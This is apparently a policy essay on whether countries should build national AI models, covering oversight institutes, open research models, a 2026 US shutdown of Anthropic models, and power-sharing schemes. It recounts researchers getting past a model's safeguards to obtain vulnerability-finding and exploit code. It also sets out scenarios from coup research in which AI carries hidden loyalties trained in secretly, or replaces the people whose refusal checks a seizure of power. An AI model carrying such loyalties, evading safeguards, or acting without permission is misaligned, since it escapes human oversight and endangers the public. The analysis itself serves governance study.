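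A British frontier effort would probably not have prevented any of this. It would have given the testers a British model to examine but not Mythos 5.1, and they most need to examine the strongest American models. The European Union is a rough comparison. Mistral is based there, yet the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI was already testing Mythos 5 in July.

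Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He may be right about early access to American models, but UK AISI could still test downloadable models and the government's own systems without anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to do more research on verification, meaning ways to check whether others are keeping their promises about AI.

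### Standing in international talks

Very little of Britain's standing in AI safety comes from owning a model. It hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and ten other countries have since set up institutes like its own, often with British help. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs it. Arguing for it on 30 November, he cited a letter in which UK AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

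Membership in the international network of evaluation institutes doesn't depend on building models. Kenya is a member, while several countries with national models, such as the UAE, are not.

A state can take part in international discussions about AI without influencing them. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and British expertise is unlikely to change his mind. A state at the frontier could bargain by offering to slow down or withhold a model if others did the same. This is the best version of the argument that building models gives a state standing, but no national effort is close enough to the frontier for such an offer to matter much.

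Owning a model can also change the rules a government asks for. In 2023, the French and German governments backed Mistral and Aleph Alpha. That same year, during the debate over the EU's AI Act, they joined Italy in warning against regulation that impedes innovation, as Chavez recounts. They might have done so anyway, but a government with a company to protect has a reason to use its place in negotiations to argue for weaker rules.

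### What Apertus lets researchers do

Publicly funded models could also help regulators as research material. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished weights. The Swiss developers of Apertus also published their training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

Suppose a model gives correct advice on growing a dangerous virus. With a closed model, or with the weights alone, a tester can't easily tell whether the model worked the answer out or repeated a document. With Apertus, a researcher can search the training data for the answer. If a document contains it, they can compare checkpoints from before and after the model saw that document. They can also resume training from an earlier checkpoint without the document to see if the ability disappears. A regulator could use the results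 to decide which texts developers should filter out.

The Apertus team described a related experiment in its 2025 technical report. To stop the model from reciting its training data, the developers left a small fraction of the tokens out of the training objective, so the model wasn't trained to predict them. They also planted passages from old books in the data a known number of times, then checked how much the finished model could recite. They reported that leaving tokens out strongly suppressed word-for-word recall without hurting performance. They were mainly concerned with copyright and privacy, but others could use planted passages to measure how often a model has to see a dangerous text before it can repeat it.

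*Deep Ignorance* remains the more informative study for catastrophic risk. Its researchers trained their own models so they could vary the data from the start. Apertus saves other researchers much of the expense of training a model, but it is too weak to show how a frontier agent might behave when it finds a flaw in its test environment.

Anyone can download Switzerland's Apertus model, so a regulator in Kenya gets the same research material as one in Switzerland. This is good for oversight everywhere, but it weakens the case for each country building its own model, especially as the UAE's K2 Think V2 already matches Apertus on openness. It is harder for Switzerland to share the experience of the people who trained Apertus.

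### Three ways to spend $80 million

UK AISI appears to receive about $80 million a year. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV, puts the American institute's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Another government with as much to spend on oversight could use it for a frontier model, a smaller research model or an institute of its own.

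The British institute's annual budget of $80 million would cover little of the cost of a frontier model. South Korea plans to invest $3.5 billion in its frontier programme, which would pay for the institute for more than forty years. If a government spent the whole $80 million on renting chips at $2.50 an hour, it could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, at the speed assumed for Lumen. That is about 23 times the training compute of the first K-EXAONE, but the government would have no money left for staff, data or failed runs.

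Small models are much cheaper to train. One like Singapore's original 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION would cost about $100,000 at the same rates, so a team could train fifty versions for $5 million, changing one thing each time. Training one model the size of the larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would take about $15 million of chip time.

| Spending | What a regulator would learn | What it still couldn't do |
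|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | How large training runs work and fail, and how much a safety delay costs a developer | Test other developers' unreleased models, or judge its own without a conflict of interest |
| Smaller research model | How training data and methods affect dangerous knowledge and refusals | Study abilities that only the strongest models have |
| Evaluation institute with computing power | What leading models can do, and how easily testers get past their safeguards | See how a closed model was trained, or test one that its developer withholds |

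For oversight alone, the institute is the best choice, provided it spends perhaps a tenth of its budget on training small models. Building a frontier model teaches the most about training at scale, but most of that knowledge stays with the developer's engineers. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), argues that frontier-scale capability is neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. It similarly advises governments to secure access to the best models and invest in people who can evaluate them.

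A state can share computers between building AI and overseeing it more easily than it can share staff, because an engineer can't work for the developer and the regulator at the same time. A public supercomputer can train a national model one month and run evaluations the next. UK AISI has priority access to the British government's public computing programmes, which are worth more than £1.5 billion and include the machine that Cosine is using.

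### Access in exchange for safety commitments

Few governments are building models in order to oversee AI better. Sovereignty debates rarely concern shared catastrophic risks and focus more on access to the technology, according to the memo on the June 2026 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance.

The memo suggests that this interest in access could serve safety, because the United States could guarantee access in exchange for safety and security commitments. Even a country that can do most things with cheaper models may want the best ones for a few purposes. For example, Brazil might get guaranteed use of a leading model to find flaws in its banks' software. In return, it could agree to report AI accidents, guard any weights stored on its territory, and test its own models before publishing them.

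Song and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that already exists, in which the UAE gets secure access to advanced American computing in return for accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. But those conditions protect American technology from a rival and do little to prevent accidents or misuse in the UAE.

One of the three obstacles the memo names is that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. In June, for instance, the US government cut off even allied countries' cyber defenders from Anthropic's newest models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would help if a company withdrew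 access, but the US government caused the June cut-off, and a new president might not honour a predecessor's guarantee.

Another obstacle is leverage. The bargain works best for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what others could offer. Even a country with leverage may be able to use it only once, because the United States would then look for other suppliers.

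The last obstacle is that governments more worried about AI displacing informal workers care little about commitments on catastrophic risk. Such a government might sign the commitments to get the model and then do little to carry them out. The United States could begin with dangers these governments already recognise, such as attacks on banks and power grids, and make continued access depend on tests and incident reports that outsiders can check.

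A deal that covers only the use of a model would do little for oversight. The partner country's testers would also need access to the model before its release and to a version with weaker safeguards, and the deal would need to set a limit on how long an American review can delay them.

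## National models as a counterweight to concentrated power

Many governments want their own AI models because, even with guaranteed access to American ones, Washington would still have the final say. If a few companies or states control the most capable AI, everyone else has to hope that they use it well. Supporters of national models argue that this control would be less dangerous if more countries had their own AI. But a model that frees a country from foreign control also gives its own government more power, so the argument depends on whether one worries more about power being concentrated internationally or within each country.

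### Among companies, among states and inside a state

When a handful of companies own all the best AI models, power over AI is concentrated in their hands. They can decide who uses the models and on what terms, or keep the strongest for themselves.

Power over AI is concentrated among states when a few governments have authority over the firms that develop it and the computers those firms need. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

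Power can also concentrate inside one state if a president, ruling party or general controls the AI that the government relies on and no court, legislature or civil servant can stop them.

A national model may make power less concentrated among companies and among states but more concentrated within the country that builds it. The UAE's Falcon, for example, gives other countries a supplier outside the United States and China, but it also gives the UAE government a system that no foreign company can switch off. South Korea's contestants are private companies, so the government has less control over their models than Abu Dhabi has over Falcon. The equity it plans to buy in its frontier programme would give it more control.

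### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending against cyberattacks. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring the company to get the department's permission before any foreign national used either model, as Ghaffary and Eastland recount in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

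The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if the result is right, the shutdown did little to keep the capability away from attackers.

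The suspension took the models away from defenders. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives complained about this in a letter to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers worldwide could use Fable 5 again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its new models, computing power for testing them, and staff to work on the government's priorities. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint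 of an Axios report.

#### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month because the White House asked it to, though it was not under a similar order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model went first to about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. An AFP report in Digital Journal is headlined *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

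OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

#### How other countries reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and its partners would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it is never good to have only one option. The shutdown strengthened his case for a plan he already had. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, his government had announced a $2.3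 billion AI strategy, including a national supercomputer, eight days before the American order.

In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, and wanted the country to develop its own leading models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own models or would "face digital colonization", as Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) recommended that Europe develop its own computing power and frontier research.

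Others drew different lessons. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and build alliances, because the benefit of closing a small gap might not justify a race. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, sought wider access to the American models. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic’s*). At their summit, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or their companies access to advanced American models.

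### What the shutdown proves

The June episode shows that depending on American models is dangerous. One government cut off every foreign user, including close allies, within hours by private letter. The episode also shows that a country can't protect itself by buying from several American companies, because the White House could influence OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month. In September it asked both companies to withhold new models from British government testers, but it had reversed that request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

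But the shutdown doesn't prove that a national frontier model is the right remedy. A backup is useful only if it is better than the other models the country can still use. Anyone who loses access to a leading American model can still download China's GLM-5.3, which scores well above South Korea's Motif 3, so Motif 3 would not reduce the loss.

National models look more useful if a ministry refuses to run Chinese ones. The ministry could still use Anthropic's older models, but another American order might cut off access to those too. A trustworthy domestic model would then be worth having, even if it scored much lower. But it wouldn't need to be near the frontier, and the ministry could get much the same protection by keeping a copy of another friendly country's open-weight model.

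The government gave security as its reason for the controls and lifted them after 18 days, so the episode also doesn't show that Washington wanted to dominate its allies. Some power to recall a model is desirable, since shutting down a dangerous model worldwide might prevent a disaster. That recall would not cover a national model with the same abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent process set out in law.

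The lack of a clear process for choosing trusted partners is a sign of concentrated power inside the United States. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that nobody outside the administration knew how a company became one. Officials with this much discretion could reward political friends and punish critics. Another government that owned its country's best model could do the same, perhaps with less press attention.

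### The argument for rival capacity

The case for national models as a counterweight needs three premises:

1. Concentrated control of advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Rival capacity, held by people outside that control, can prevent or limit the harm.
3. National models will be good enough to provide this capacity.

#### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed argument for the first premise. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do the work of these soldiers and officials would remove that protection.

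An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If AI replaces 15 of them, the plotters need only five people, and the chance rises to about 59%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent, but the plotters would still be better off with fewer people to persuade.

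Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could secretly train a loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might then spread to the army and to later models that the first one helped build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The plotters might be company executives as well as politicians or generals.

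These scenarios would require much more capable and reliable systems than today's national models. But the first premise is plausible for future AI, and the damage could be hard to reverse, because a ruler who no longer needed many people's cooperation would have less to fear from an uprising.

A national model would affect each of these dangers differently. It could help against exclusive access if it were nearly as capable as the leading models. If a country would otherwise run its army on foreign AI, a national model would replace the risk that foreigners had built in a hidden loyalty with the risk that its own engineers or officials had. It would not stop a head of state from demanding AI loyal to him, and he could get it more easily from a national developer he controlled than from a foreign supplier, which might refuse.

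#### Whether several projects check each other

A related debate is whether Western countries should have one project to develop artificial general intelligence or several. Supporters of a single project hope that it would end the race among Western companies and be easier to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found the overall effect very unclear, partly because a merged project might intensify the race with China. It tentatively opposed merging because of the risk of concentrating power.

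Several projects can check each other. If one company's executives tried to misuse their best model, the government could turn to a rival for advice and cyber defence. Staff who objected could work elsewhere, and outsiders could compare the companies' models to look for suspicious behaviour. If there were only one project, outsiders would have no similar model to compare with its own, and the project's staff would be best placed to judge whether the model was safe.

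This is a good reason to keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separate, since they have similar capabilities and can respond to one another quickly. It is a weaker reason to add developers that trail far behind. But American companies can't do much to check the American government, which has authority over all of them. A capable developer in another country would be harder for Washington to control, which is the best reason to think national models add something that competition between companies does not.

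Even then, a national model would mostly protect the country that had it. A South Korean model couldn't stop a coup in Washington, though it might leave South Korea less exposed to whoever won. Several national models could also prevent any one state from dominating the others while still helping many rulers dominate their own people.

#### Whether trailing models are good enough

The last premise is the weakest at present. How good a model has to be depends on the job. A model that drafts documents and answers officials' questions can be years out of date and still keep a ministry working through a cut-off, but one meant to defend a country's networks against the best AI hackers can't be far behind them.

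A constant lag in time can also mean a growing difference in ability. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every d months. A model that is L months behind can then handle tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the doubling time is seven months, a national developer with a 12-month lag is behind by a factor of about 3.3. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to four months, the same lag puts it behind by a factor of eight. National developers would therefore have to shorten their lag just to remain as useful a counterweight as they are now.

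National models also depend on American hardware. South Korea's contestants, for instance, train on Nvidia chips. The United States restricted chip exports long before model exports, and its earlier controls mainly targeted hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Chips already in South Korea would still work after an export ban, so the country could keep using its current model. But it would struggle to train a better one, so its independence would be worth less each year.

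Some national developers may become more closely tied to American technology. The American AI Export Program includes a plan to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to the best American models. These arrangements could help these developers obtain chips and customers but would also give Washington more ways to pressure them.

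A national model that trails the frontier can still improve a country's bargaining position. If a foreign supplier threatens to cut off access to its AI, a tolerable fallback weakens the threat by reducing the harm a cut-off would do. The government is then somewhat more able to refuse the supplier's demands, but this is much less than the power to restrain a state that is misusing the best AI in the world.

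Today's national models do little to reduce the concentration of power among states because they lag behind the frontier. That lag matters much less for domestic surveillance, so these models could already increase the concentration of power inside the countries that build them.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

Political scientists had a similar dispute about whether more nuclear powers would make the world safer. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that they might, if the weapons spread slowly. In his view, nuclear war is so destructive that leaders avoid anything likely to start it. A weak state can deter a strong one without matching its arsenal, because a few warheads that survive an attack can destroy several cities in return.

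Scott Sagan replied that nuclear weapons are controlled by organisations, which don't always do what a sensible leader would want. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz, he warned that military officers in new nuclear states might favour attacking a rival before it could build a secure force. They might also leave their own weapons exposed to attack, or have accidents.

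His earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a near miss during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Minnesota saw something, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off.

The historical evidence doesn't settle the dispute. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports Waltz's view, but the near misses suggest that luck played a part. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998 and fought a war in Kashmir the following year. Waltz's supporters can point out that the war stayed limited, while Sagan's supporters can point out that nuclear weapons didn't prevent it.

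Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons does not carry over to national AI, for three reasons. A small nuclear force can deter a large one because a few explosions would do enough damage. Nobody has found a level of AI capability that would deter a stronger rival in the same way, and a model two years behind the leader's might offer no protection against it. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, which is easier after a missile strike than after a cyberattack. Finally, deterrence assumes that leaders decide when to use the weapon, but an AI agent might act without anyone's permission.

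The spread of AI is also harder to control than the spread of nuclear weapons, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them, while making a warhead takes rare materials and a large industry. Finally, Waltz was writing about threats between states. A ruler can't use a nuclear weapon to run a tax office or watch his own citizens, so the argument doesn't cover concentration of power inside a state.

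Sagan's side of the argument applies better to AI, because it is about organisations rather than weapons. A ministry that misjudges a test result or connects a model to the wrong network would be making the sort of mistake he described. The consequences would usually be far smaller, at least with today's national models. But officials use AI every day, so they have many more chances to make mistakes than nuclear forces do.

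### Sharing control with fewer developers

Governments could share control of advanced AI without each building a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. Other proposals would create an international laboratory or have middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier developer of their own) buy access together.

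| Arrangement | Member states | Who would control the weights | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The United States and its allies | The partnership, though the host country could seize them | The United States could overrule its partners |
| Shared laboratory | Any countries that join and pay | The laboratory, under a council of its members | It may add a developer without replacing any |
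| Pooled purchasing | Middle powers such as Canada, Britain and the EU countries | Normally the supplier | A contract can't stop the supplier's government |

#### An allied partnership

Belfield's project would carry out the largest training runs, in data centres that governments could monitor and secure. He argues that it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project led by a technology company or a single state. It would also reduce the number of frontier developers if it took over training from the companies and its members agreed not to compete with it.

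The June order is a serious problem for this plan because being an ally didn't protect any country from it. If the machines were in the United States, an American president could cut off the other members and keep the model. Those members would need real control over the weights, which votes alone wouldn't give them.

Several governments could keep a model's weights encrypted and divide the key among themselves. Suppose five governments hold parts of the key, any three can authorise a new use, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving an abusive one. The chance that at least three approve it is about 6%. Requiring all five to approve would lower that to 0.03%. But if each government also has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate use, requiring unanimity would block that use 67% of the time, compared with 6% under the three-of-five rule.

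The members would also need a separate rule for emergencies. If any government could shut the model down alone, it could stop a dangerous model quickly, but it could also repeat the June cut-off. One solution would be to let each member order a pause of a few days and require a majority to extend it. None of this would work if the host could extract the weights from the running machines, so the partners would need inspectors in the data centre and preferably hardware they all trusted.

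Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a partial precedent, which MacAskill and Hadshar discuss in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the best technology, and Comsat, the company representing it, began with 61% of the votes. That share fell as more countries joined. The United States might accept a similar arrangement for AI, but its allies would be taking a risk if the most dangerous decisions came while it still had a majority.

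#### A shared laboratory

People who propose an international AI laboratory often compare it to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and each member state has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory with similar rules would give small members more influence than they would have in a partnership led by the United States.

But particle physics has few military uses, and CERN publishes its results. An AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous models secret, perhaps from some of its member countries' scientists. It would also need vast amounts of computing power. Even if every country outside the United States and China pooled its computing power, the laboratory would have only about a ninth as much as those two countries together. American companies use some of the computing power in those other countries, so the real figure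 would be lower.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. If members kept their national programmes, the laboratory would be just one more developer. Making it the only one would end the race, but would give enormous power to whoever ran it. The plan would also need the agreement of the United States and China, which have the most to give up.

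A more modest joint laboratory could still be worthwhile for middle powers if it replaced several weak national programmes, because its members could then pay for one good safety team and one secure site. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

#### Pooled purchasing

Buying access together would be the quickest of the three options to arrange, and it would add no developers. A group of countries with large markets could demand notice before any cut-off, early access for government testers, and equal treatment for all members. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic want foreign customers, so Macron's point about unreliable American AI gives these countries some leverage.

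But a contract couldn't have stopped the June order, because Anthropic had to obey its own government. The EU had a milder version of this problem when it bought Covid-19 vaccines for its members. Joint buying helped small countries get doses on the same terms as large ones, but in early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than the EU expected.

The buyers could ask the supplier to keep a copy of the weights in a member country, for use only if it cut them off. The US government would probably object, and the copy would be another target for thieves. The buyers could instead choose an older model as the reserve, or divide their spending among suppliers in several countries, such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Dividing the spending would keep a few non-American companies in business without requiring every government to create one.

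Pooled purchasing would do little to limit the concentration of power within a country, since each government would still decide how to use what it bought. An allied partnership or shared laboratory could do more if foreign members had the right to read the model's usage logs and help decide on new uses. A president who wanted to use the model against his own citizens would then have to get past foreign officials he couldn't dismiss.
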